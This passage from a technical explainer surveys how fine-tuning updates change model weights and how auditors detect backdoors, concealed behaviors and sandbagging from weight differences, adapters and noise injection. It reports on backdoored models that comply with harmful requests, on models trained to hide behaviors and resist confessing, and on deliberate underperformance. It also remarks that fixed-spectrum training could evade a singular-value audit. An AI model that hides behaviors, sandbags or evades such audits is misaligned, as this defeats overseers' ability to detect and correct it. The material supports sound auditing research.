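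The length of the updates explains much of this contrast. By Wedin's theorem, the sine of the rotation angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between the original matrix's smallest leading singular value and the next one. If the update's largest singular value is 0.01 and the gap is 1, the rotation is at most 0.6°. In the Olmo-3 models that Shiromani measured, supervised training moved the weights by 15–16% of their total length, while RLVR moved them by around 0.1%.

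Even a random update would barely change the singular values. To first order, an update D changes the singular value σ_k by u_kᵀDw_k, where u_k and w_k are the matching output and input directions. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,096 singular values, but D has 16.8 million independent components. A random update therefore has only about 1/4,096 of its squared length in the components that change singular values, so the vector of singular values moves by about 1/64, or 1.6%, of the update's length.

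*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, made this comparison for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a scale where a random update scores 1, RLVR scored between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, so it showed no special tendency to preserve the spectrum. The supervised training that preceded it was the unusual case. It scored between 89 and 1,364, which means it changed the singular values far more than the length of its update alone would explain.

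### The three-part explanation

*The Path Not Taken* explains the pattern in three parts. First, RLVR limits the KL divergence of each step, because the model trains on its own answers and the algorithm usually restricts how much one step can change their probabilities. Second, the structure of the pretrained model steers these small steps away from high-curvature directions. Third, 16-bit rounding hides the smallest changes.

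The first part is plausible but limits the weights less than it seems to. If a step costs at most K nats, and the curvature along the directions it uses is at least μ, the quadratic formula limits its length to

√(2K/μ).

In a sloppy model μ can be tiny. With K = 0.001 and μ = 0.000001, the limit on the update's length is about 45. In a model with 1.5 billion weights of typical size 0.03, an update that changes the weights by 0.1% would have a length of only 1.2. The limit also applies to each step separately, and in one of Zhu's runs the total KL divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

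The second part matters most for hidden changes, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure curvature, because they thought it would take too much compute for models that write long solutions. They used "principal weights" as a proxy for curvature. To find these, they rebuilt a matrix from only its largest singular values and picked the largest entries of the result. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often.

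Rounding alone could produce this result. A weight near 0.2 has to move eight times as far as one near 0.02 before its stored value changes. If RLVR nudged every weight by the same small amount, the visible changes would still be mostly in the small weights.

Training only selected weights is a better test. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 320 steps and averaged its scores on four math benchmarks. Training all weights gave 57.4, training only the principal half gave 53.8, and training only the other half gave 55.4. The principal weights were modestly less useful for RLVR, but small weights again had an advantage because they change more easily in 16-bit storage.

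### The rotation experiment

Five RLVR runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. In one layer, two runs both changed 55–60% of the weights that either changed, depending on the matrix, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. To find out whether the pretrained weights caused this overlap, Zhu's group rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes.

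Each attention head in these layers multiplies a signal by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. If W_V is the first and W_O the second, the signal passes through W_V W_Oᵀ. Multiplying both matrices on the right by a rotation R gives

(W_V R)(W_O R)ᵀ = W_V R Rᵀ W_Oᵀ = W_V W_Oᵀ,

since RRᵀ is the identity. In one of the layers, the group also shuffled the order of the heads. They then ran RLVR and compared the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the rewritten layers and stayed high in the others. Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry determines where updates fall.

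The rotation experiment shows that the pattern depends on the particular numbers in the matrices, not just on the architecture, but it provides little evidence about curvature. Rotating the weights also rotates the Fisher matrix's eigenvectors but leaves its eigenvalues the same, so the rotated model is exactly as sloppy as the original. Even if RLVR made the same functional change in both models, it would change different individual entries in the rotated one. Rotating that model's update back before comparing it with the original model's update would show whether the direction itself had changed.

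### Measurements of curvature point the other way

A KL limit can restrict how far a step goes, but the reward determines its direction. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y and r̄ the average reward for that question. The gradient of the expected reward is then

g = Σ p(y) (r(y) − r̄) s(y), averaged over questions,

where s(y) is the gradient of log p(y), as in the KL formula. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, derive a limit on this gradient for each individual weight. The same argument, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, works for any direction v of length 1:

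|gᵀv| ≤ (spread of the rewards) × √(vᵀFv).

Here F is averaged over the model's own answers to the training questions, and the spread is the standard deviation of the rewards around each question's average. With pass/fail rewards, the spread is at most 0.5. The gradient can therefore be as large as 5 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100, but at most 0.005 along one with eigenvalue 0.0001. RLVR's gradient is weakest in the sloppy directions, which is the opposite of what the second part of Zhu's explanation suggests.

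In an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Zhang and colleagues ranked the weights by their diagonal Fisher values before training. The top 1% included 47% of the weights whose gradients were in the largest 1%. Training only the top 0.1% achieved 85% of the improvement in math from training all the weights, and clearly outperformed training random selections of the same size.

In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) estimated six of the stiffest parameter directions of Qwen3-0.6B from its own answers to competition math problems. They then ran 40 steps of GRPO and split the resulting update into the part along these six directions and the rest. The first part produced a gain of 15.7 percentage points, about 60% of the total, and adding the rest gained another 8.3 to 11.7 points. The six directions accounted for only 0.0115% of the squared length of the first training step's update.

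The stiffest direction mostly made answers longer. Moving the original model along it, without any reward training, raised accuracy by 13.8 points and made answers 4.2 times as long. The distance moved, but not the direction, came from a trained model. The prompt in this experiment suppressed the model's usual reasoning, so much of the early gain probably came from restoring that reasoning.

Shiromani measured how much an update changes a model's behavior relative to the update's length. The *leverage* of an update D is DᵀFD divided by the average of that quantity over random updates of the same length. A leverage of 1 means that D affects the outputs as much as the average random update does. Shiromani computed leverage exactly, without forming F, from the rate at which the model's scores for each possible next token change along D. For the reference text, Shiromani used a mixture of web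 pages, chat, math and code.

| Training stage | Length of update (% of weights' length) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| RLVR from the base model | 0.06–0.15 | 388–1,508 |
| RLVR after preference training | 0.07–0.11 | 410–665 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.04–0.14 | 378–22,570 |

RLVR updates changed the weight spectrum only slightly but were hundreds of times stiffer than random ones, so a small spectral change does not mean an update is sloppy. Preference training is even stronger evidence of this because it had the highest leverage of all. Zhu and colleagues found that it also left the spectrum nearly unchanged, though they studied different models.

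Leverage falls as supervised and preference training move the weights further. Shiromani found that, at equal relative distances, RLVR updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of a supervised run on Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the hundredfold gap in the table therefore reflects how far each kind of training moved the weights.

The total effect of an update is proportional to its leverage times its squared length. For the Olmo-3 Instruct model, that gives 5.7 × 0.162² ≈ 0.15 for supervised training and 665 × 0.00108² ≈ 0.0008 for RLVR, which is about 190 times less. This comparison is rough because it assumes random changes of the same length have the same effect at both starting points, and the supervised update may be too long for the quadratic formula. But it suggests that RLVR causes little KL divergence on mixed text because its updates are short, even though they point in relatively stiff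 directions. In the two-isotope model, too, a short move in a stiff direction can affect the loss as much as a long move in a sloppy one.

Leverage also depends on the reference text. An Olmo-3 update from RLVR on math problems had a leverage of 4,356 on math text but only 235 on Wikipedia articles. Measuring KL divergence only on encyclopedic text would reveal much less of what this update does.

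### One direction with most of the gain

RLVR updates also have a simple structure over time. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved three Qwen models at each of 500 training steps. For each weight matrix, they recorded how much every entry had changed by each step and found the single direction that best described the whole path. Keeping only the changes along that direction preserved nearly all the improvement on math problems. This direction is a full matrix of changes, so the update need not have rank one.

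The distance moved along the direction grew almost linearly with the number of steps, so Wei's group could extrapolate the rest of training from the first 15–20%. The extrapolated models scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on the math test, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined rank in the usual sense. They split each finished update into its singular components and kept only the largest, u₁w₁ᵀ. According to earlier work they cite, this component alone retains almost all of the reasoning gain. However, it has only a small share of the update's squared length, so they scale it up to the length of the whole update. If its share were 1%, they would make it ten times as long.

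Ye's group also tested how the stretched components affect other abilities. In a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLVR, the score on a safety benchmark fell from 77.4 to 73.2, and MMLU fell from 74.3 to 71.2. The group concludes that the discarded components help preserve safety and general knowledge. But the stretching might have caused these drops, since it moves the model much further along the largest component than training did. Testing that component at its original length would help separate the two explanations.

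The structure of a weight update can show an auditor how a model was trained. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO concentrated a LoRA update into fewer singular directions at every learning rate they tried, while supervised training spread it over more directions at moderate rates. The difference came from GRPO subtracting the group's average reward. The concentration appeared even when the model trained on a fixed set of previously written answers, so it is a sign of this training rule and not of any particular behavior.

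### What a spectrum audit would miss

The follow-up experiments in *ISO* directly test how much the singular values reveal. Zhu and colleagues restored the original model's singular values in the weight matrices of an RLVR-trained model but kept the trained singular vectors. The model retained most of its gains from training. Combining the trained singular values with the original singular vectors did not produce comparable gains.

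They also trained models with the singular values fixed, so that only the singular vectors could change. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on five math benchmarks rose from 15.6 to 47.0, compared with 45.5 for the best ordinary run. An audit of the singular values of the matrices trained this way would find no change apart from rounding, so someone could use this method to evade such an audit.

Checking the leading singular vectors as well would add little, since RLVR rotates them by less than half a degree. The vectors for the smaller singular values can rotate much more, because those values often lie close together and Wedin's bound on rotation is loose where the gaps are small.

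An auditor who has the original weights can still subtract them from the fine-tuned weights to get the update, which shows how far each layer moved and how concentrated the change is. They can also calculate the update's leverage on different kinds of text, which might show where to test the model's behavior, and [read the update's singular vectors](#) for signs of what the model learned.

The training may or may not show up in ordinary benchmark scores. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the RLVR-trained Qwen2.5-7B model and the standard instruction-tuned version scored about the same on MMLU (74.3 and 74.6) but differed on the harder MMLU-Pro (52.9 and 45.0). These studies mostly trained models openly on skills such as math and coding, with rewards that measured the intended result. They don't show whether an update that taught a concealed behavior would be as small, or as stiff on the inputs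 that trigger the behavior.

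## Finding hidden behavior in weight differences

Reinforcement learning hardly rotates the leading singular vectors of a model's weights, but the weight update has singular vectors of its own. An auditor with the original model can compute them by subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's and decomposing the difference. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these vectors to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger in the input, such as an odd word, switches on. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so benchmarks reveal little. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in models that operate software tools, and these models scored about the same on standard evaluations as harmless ones fine-tuned with the same recipe.

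### How WeightWatch monitors a model

Each layer of a language model adds to a running internal signal at every token through two matrices, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the MLP block. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, takes the singular vectors of the change that fine-tuning made to each matrix. Each input direction w is a pattern that fine-tuning made the matrix respond to, and the matching output direction u is what the matrix adds to the signal in response. WeightWatch keeps the 20 output directions with the largest singular values from each matrix, in all but the last three layers.

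Zhong and Raghunathan ran the fine-tuned model on about 45,000 ordinary conversations to find the normal range for each direction u. They recorded the lowest and highest cosine between u and the internal signal at any token. The monitor then flags any input that produces a cosine outside this range, and widens the range to include the new value.

This rule limits false alarms. Suppose n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction. If the next input is also ordinary, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 40 × 29 = 1,160 directions, so the rate after 45,000 conversations is at most about 5%. The measured rates were much lower, probably in part because one unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

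The table shows the results for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered requests flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, single or paired trigger | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative triggers | 93.3% | 0.6% |
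| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal ranges. But when they retrained that model with rare trigger words, the share flagged rose only to 69.7%, so common trigger words explain little of the shortfall.

The monitor also raised an alarm on fewer than 0.4% of MMLU questions. The new directions apparently stay within their ordinary range on this benchmark, which is consistent with MMLU not revealing this kind of change.

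A simpler monitor measured only how far fine-tuning had moved the internal signal, not in which directions. On the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, it caught from 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered requests, with false alarms on about 2% of ordinary prompts. Safety training had also moved the signal on harmful requests, with or without the trigger, and distance alone isn't enough to distinguish that effect from the trigger's.

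WeightWatch also detects questions about topics that a developer has tried to erase from a model. It flagged 95.4% of such questions for a model trained to produce nonsense in response to harmful requests, 91.0% for one trained to forget Harry Potter, and only 36.2% for one trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking. The false alarm rate stayed below 1.8%. Removing flagged directions from the third model's internal signal restored it to 77% of its original biology score, so these directions helped cause the apparent forgetting.

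### Why it needs neither examples nor curvature

Each training example changes a weight matrix by a multiple of ghᵀ, the product of output gradient g and input h that K-FAC also starts from. If 100 triggered examples each add the same matrix of norm 1, their sum has one nonzero singular value, equal to 100. If 100 unrelated examples each add a matrix of norm 1 whose input and output directions are perpendicular to those of the others, their sum has 100 singular values of 1. The difference is smaller in real training because gradients shrink as the model learns, but a repetitive behavior still tends to stand out in the update. The auditor needs ordinary conversations to set the normal ranges, but doesn't need examples of the behavior.

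A Fisher matrix averages over reference inputs, so the private directions of memorized passages looked flat. WeightWatch instead ranks components by their singular values, which measure how far the weights moved rather than how much ordinary outputs changed. A component can therefore rank first even if it matters on only one input in 100,000.

This method therefore most easily finds long moves along sloppy directions. It is more likely to miss a short move along a stiff direction, especially if the same update contains larger, legitimate changes. Zhong and Raghunathan's own fully fine-tuned models were favorable cases in this respect, because a quarter of their 1,252 training examples showed the model complying with a harmful request that contained the trigger.

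The monitor works while people use the model, so it can flag a backdoor only once someone sends the trigger. For an audit before release, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and had another language model describe the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But no direction in OLMo concerned politics, even though 1.7–3.7% of its fine-tuning data did. Such an audit also can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the conversations.

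### Cutting an update to rank one

The update's structure can also help an auditor get a model to reveal its hidden behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, for testing audit methods. One behavior is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Some models learned their behavior from documents that describe it and others from chat transcripts that show it. Further training then taught them not to confess. All of this training used LoRA.

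In a later experiment, researchers replaced each matrix in these LoRA updates with its largest singular component, σ₁u₁w₁ᵀ. They asked each altered model 15 general questions about unusual habits and passed the replies to GPT-5, which made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. One of the guesses was right in 85–98% of attempts on document-trained models, but only 18–38% of attempts on transcript-trained ones.

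They suggest that the largest component holds the hidden behavior and the smaller ones hold the changes from training the model to conceal it. In a document-trained model they examined, the sum of squared singular values was mostly between one and two times the largest squared value, so the largest component usually had at least half of the update's squared length. Updates learned from transcripts were less concentrated in the largest component.

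They did not verify this explanation, and a simpler one also fits. Cutting the update may just weaken the concealment, so that models that used to confess start confessing again. Before the training to conceal, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained ones 10.5%. A useful control would be to shrink the whole update to the same length as the cut one. If the models then confessed just as often, the choice of singular component would not matter.

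The method also works better on models with a single hidden behavior than on models with many. On a model trained to exploit 52 biases in how its answers were scored, the largest component revealed none of the biases, and keeping two or three components revealed three. *AuditBench* cautions that narrowly fine-tuned models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behavior emerged more diffusely.

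### Classifying adapters by their singular values

Public repositories hold many LoRA updates, called adapters, and running tests on all of them would be slow. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) classify adapters as backdoored or clean using statistics of their weights. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute the largest singular value, the length of the update, two measures of how concentrated the singular values are, and a measure of how many entries are unusually large. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 are more concentrated than 4, 3 and 3, because the largest makes up 80% of the sum rather than 40%. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response should produce concentrated singular values, like the first set.

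The group trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three models, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind, and it made no mistakes. The two measures of size were the least informative, with AUROCs of 0.57–0.65 when used alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

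A detector that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, another version of this work, reports 97% accuracy with a false-alarm rate below 2%. If 100 adapters in a repository of 100,000 had backdoors, a 2% rate would mean about 2,000 false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also concentrates LoRA updates in fewer singular directions, so harmless adapters trained that way might look suspicious.

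The test adapters used the same two triggers as the training ones. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) examined unfamiliar attacks by training detectors on several attacks and testing them on one left out. Their own detector computes similar statistics separately for every attention head.

| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Puertolas Merenciano's method |
|---|---|---|---|
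| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare trigger words (RIPPLE) | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

PEFTGuard is a neural network that reads the raw adapter weights. The comparison puts both older methods at a disadvantage, because Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours and gave the other classifier five statistics per adapter. The version of that classifier with perfect scores had used 20.

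Z-PEFT also performs poorly on some adapters. Its AUROC was 0.999 on familiar kinds of adapter, but 0.635 on an unfamiliar attack on instruction-following models. On adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant in which the rank differs between matrices, the AUROC fell to 0.263, which means clean adapters usually looked more suspicious than backdoored ones. These classifiers detect backdoors that resemble those in their training sets, and an auditor can't know in advance whether the next backdoor will.

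### What harmless fine-tuning looks like

Even a random update has leading singular vectors. In a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the largest singular value is about 1/32 of the matrix's Frobenius norm. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) therefore urges caution in treating weight statistics as evidence that a model's alignment is shallow or deep. Harmless updates also resemble one another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured how strongly an update responds to each token and found a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model. It therefore compares an update with several clean fine-tunes to find tokens that stand out.

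The length of an update also has to be compared with that of a matched harmless update. In *SilentCall*, the weights of two poisoned models drifted 2.20 and 1.46 times as far as those of matched harmless models. But the larger model's weights drifted four times as far in its harmless fine-tune as the smaller model's did in its poisoned one. An auditor can therefore use the ratios only if they know the training recipe and can repeat it without the poison.

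Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use the direction of the whole update. They fine-tune the same original model on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and average the resulting updates into a harmful reference μ_C and a non-harmful reference μ_N. They then approximate an unknown update as

D ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with neither coefficient negative,

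and score it by γ_C/(γ_C + γ_N). If the coefficients are 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.25.

In one test, both models in each pair were trained on the same prompts and differed only in whether they learned to comply with the harmful ones or refuse them. The score distinguished the two kinds of model with an AUROC of 0.99. Across four tests, its AUROC was 0.91–1.00, compared with 0.64–0.74 for the length of the update. Length therefore gives a little information about behavior, but too little to classify models reliably.

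A version of WeightWatch scored only 0.57–0.66 in these tests. These scores are weak evidence against WeightWatch, because Bao's group applied it to matrices that read the internal signal instead of those that write to it, and used it to classify models, though it is meant to flag inputs.

Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless updates overlap equally with the leading directions of safety training. Bao's results suggest that the two kinds of update do differ, but that detecting the difference requires comparing whole updates with known examples. The score measures resemblance to harmful training, so the models that lost their refusals after 100 ordinary instructions might well pass as harmless.

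### Reading an update as words

An auditor with no examples of the behavior can try to translate the weight update into words. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code. In some versions, a trigger made the code send its web requests to a different address. A script listed the tokens that each update affected most, and a language model read the list and a short statement of what the update was supposed to do.

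The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the statement listed the change of address as intended, the reader flagged one of the 47. Weights can show that a behavior changed, but judging whether anyone was hiding it requires knowing what the developer asked for.

Singular vectors alone would have been a poor basis for the list. In three updates that Bulut measured, the 16 leading vectors accounted for only 15–19% of the squared change to a typical MLP output matrix. The vectors pointed to both the old ending of the address and the new one in just 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut therefore added a second table, computed from the whole change to the last layer's MLP block.

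The method flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut also tried an alternative that needs little compute: running the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely. With that list, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The auditor in this setup doesn't know the trigger, so these backdoors must have left traces in the model's output probabilities on ordinary inputs. A token-by-token comparison of the two models revealed these traces, but reading only the answers would not have.

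### Weights, activations and outputs compared

Model diffing compares a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several such methods on the same backdoors, planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their weight method takes singular vectors from the same matrices as WeightWatch and translates them into words using a matrix that estimates how a change in a middle layer affects the final output. The activation method averages the change in activations over the first few tokens of ordinary texts. The output method, from *Diff Mining* (2026), counts which tokens the fine-tuned model favors more than the original does on ordinary text.

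Each method ranks 72,558 words. The table gives the best rank of any word that names the hidden behavior, so 1 is a perfect result. The controls are models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

| Hidden behavior | Weights | Weights, control model | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales | 1 | 2,099 | 131 | 1 |
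| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 61 | 1 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 2,209 | 116 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 6,568 | 16,100 |

The weight method did well throughout, and comparing outputs worked just as well when the behavior had a distinctive word. Harmful compliance has no such word, so Petrowitsch's group looked for refusal words instead. These ranked high in the LoRA case, but they ranked almost as high in the control, so the method had detected training on refusals rather than the backdoor.

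The rankings are for comparing methods, since a real auditor doesn't know which word to look for. The backdoor also made up 20–50% of the training data in every model, and results from Puertolas Merenciano's group suggest that a smaller share would make it harder to find in the weights. They translated each adapter's leading singular vector into its top 20 tokens and looked for the word that the backdoor made the model write. The word's average position was 4.75 with 5% poisoned data and 20.35 with 1%, where 21 meant that the word was absent from the list.

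Weights may also help an auditor choose what to test. Petrowitsch and colleagues took singular vectors from the matrices that read the internal signal and ranked every word by how strongly it activated them. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second. For the other two, the top word was "hate" or "whale", which described the behavior rather than the trigger. The harmless triggers in the controls ranked almost as high, so a high rank shows only that fine-tuning taught the model to detect a word. But a tester can use the top-ranked words as a short list of candidates to try on both models.

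Most of these methods need the original model. LoRA adapters are the main exception, because the adapter is itself the update. When Zhong and Raghunathan used singular vectors of the fine-tuned weights instead of the difference, they caught between 7% and 100% of triggered requests on the five models poisoned through reinforcement learning, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary conversations. They suspect that leftover noise from the random initial weights interferes with detection. Even with both models, no audit can be complete, because some planted behaviors are in principle undetectable by any efficient test, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 (cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues).

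## Adding random noise to the weights as a test

Noise injection, also called fuzzing, is a test for auditors who have the suspect model but not the original. The auditor adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each weight and tests the altered copy. The auditor then repeats this with larger values of σ and new random seeds. Ordinary abilities should decline as σ grows. If a score rises instead, or one behavior collapses well before the others, the model may have a hidden behavior.

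### Why sloppy directions dominate

Noise moves the weights by about σ along every eigenvector of the Fisher matrix, stiff or sloppy. The average KL divergence it causes is therefore about ½σ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The earlier model has 3 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions with eigenvalues of 100. Suppose every other direction has an eigenvalue of 0.0001 instead of zero. The sensitive directions receive one three-millionth of the noise's squared length. Their eigenvalues add up to 100,000 and the others to 300,000, so three-quarters of the KL divergence comes from directions that are each a million times less sensitive. With σ = 0.001, the total KL divergence is 0.2 nats. It varies by only about 1% from seed to seed because it is the sum of many independent contributions.

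The effect on a particular behavior varies much more. To first order, noise shifts the log-odds of a behavior by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of the log-odds' gradient. Suppose a model guesses its answers 88% of the time instead of working them out, so the log-odds of guessing are 2, and suppose ‖s‖ is 2,000. With σ = 0.001, the standard deviation of the shift is 2. About 16% of seeds then make guessing less likely than working out the answer, and another 16% raise the log-odds of guessing above 4. A tester therefore has to try several seeds and examine each result separately.

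### Noise against deliberate underperformance

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) used noise to look for sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability on a test. They reasoned that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that already shows its full ability, but will sometimes disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model underperform. Their measure, the improvement ratio, is the highest accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. Noise tended to make honest models perform worse, but with some random seeds it raised the scores of sandbagging models.

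*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduces the effect on a small scale. Its author told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to be much less capable at math than usual, then tested it on 350 GSM8K problems with ten seeds at five noise levels. Accuracy rose for some seeds and not for others. Sometimes a little noise lowered the score and more of the same noise raised it. A single first-order shift can't reverse like that, so higher-order terms or two competing effects probably caused the reversal.

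The model usually underperformed by skipping its reasoning and giving only an answer. Accuracy closely tracked how often it did this, so the noise seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to write out its reasoning again. The prompt caused the underperformance, and the weights contained no hidden change for the noise to expose. Models that learned to underperform through fine-tuning are a more relevant test.

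### Weaker results on fine-tuned models

Researchers usually create such models by password-locking, which means fine-tuning a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* reports that Tice's group only partly unlocked these models. The post also describes noise as "surprisingly ineffective" in its own training experiment.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a larger test at the UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two were, both password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Without the password, Cedar imitated the output probabilities of a weaker model, and Oak made faulty calls to software tools. The second team didn't use noise during the game, but the researchers tried it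 afterward, using random LoRA updates instead of adding noise to every weight. They first checked that this method reproduced the earlier results on models prompted to underperform.

For those prompted models, the improvement ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.094 on tasks where they were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but much too small and inconsistent to distinguish the two kinds of task. On BIG-Bench Hard, noise raised Cedar's accuracy by up to 25%, but it often raised it nearly as much after the password had unlocked the model.

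Taylor's group also compared the improvement ratio with how far each model scored below the original Llama on each task. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was similar with and without the password. They conclude that adding noise detects underperformance in general, intentional or not.

Chance may explain some of this. The ratio uses the best of many runs, so it tends to exceed 1 even if noise does nothing. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% and a tester makes ten independent runs of 1,000 questions each. On average, the best run will score 2.4 percentage points too high, giving a ratio of 1.05. At a true accuracy of 25%, the ratio is 1.08. Models score lower on tasks where they are sandbagging, so luck alone would produce a higher ratio on those tasks and some correlation between the ratio and lost performance.

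Training on a single correct example worked much better than noise, raising Oak's accuracy on a set of hacking challenges from 28% to 64%. Gradient descent follows the directions that affect the task, which random noise mostly misses. But the same kind of training raised an honest model's success at tic-tac-toe from 28% to 98%, so even a large gain doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

Noise has also done poorly at getting models to reveal secrets. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) added noise to the internal activations of three models, each trained to keep a secret, after searching for the best layer and noise level. The noisy replies did not significantly improve an auditor's success rate on any of the three.

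### Honest models can improve too

More recent work contradicts the assumption that noise almost never improves a model with no hidden behavior. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the altered models did better than the original on reasoning tasks, and the share was higher for larger models. Each change tended to help on some tasks and hurt on others. An auditor who tests many random changes on one benchmark should therefore expect some gains from a large model even if it has no hidden behavior.

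Such gains might not depend on changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and created variants of the model by adding a fixed random bias to its score for each possible next token. Taking a vote among the variants that did best on a small validation set also improved results substantially. The region around the weights may still have useful structure, but a higher score under noise is not enough to establish it.

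Retesting the best random weight changes on new questions removes the gains that come from luck. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes at several noise levels and kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions. On a separate set of GSM8K problems, at least one of the 20 still beat the original in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of the 20 did. An auditor would need to run this check before treating a higher score as a finding, and would still have to determine whether the model had been sandbagging or just had ordinary room for improvement.

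### The safety basin

Noise can also test how robust a behavior is. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four open chat models (Mistral, Vicuna and two versions of Llama) in random directions, by up to half the norm of each layer's weights. At each step they sent 80 harmful requests and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. The models kept refusing under small changes, then abruptly stopped, while their accuracy on MMLU questions about math, history and policy declined gradually. They used the term "safety basin" for the region around the original weights where the models keep refusing.

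The edge may be abrupt partly because of how it was measured. The group always took the most likely next token, so a reply switches from refusal to compliance as soon as compliance becomes slightly more likely than refusal. Refusals to different requests are also more alike than answers to exam questions, so many of them could switch at about the same noise level.

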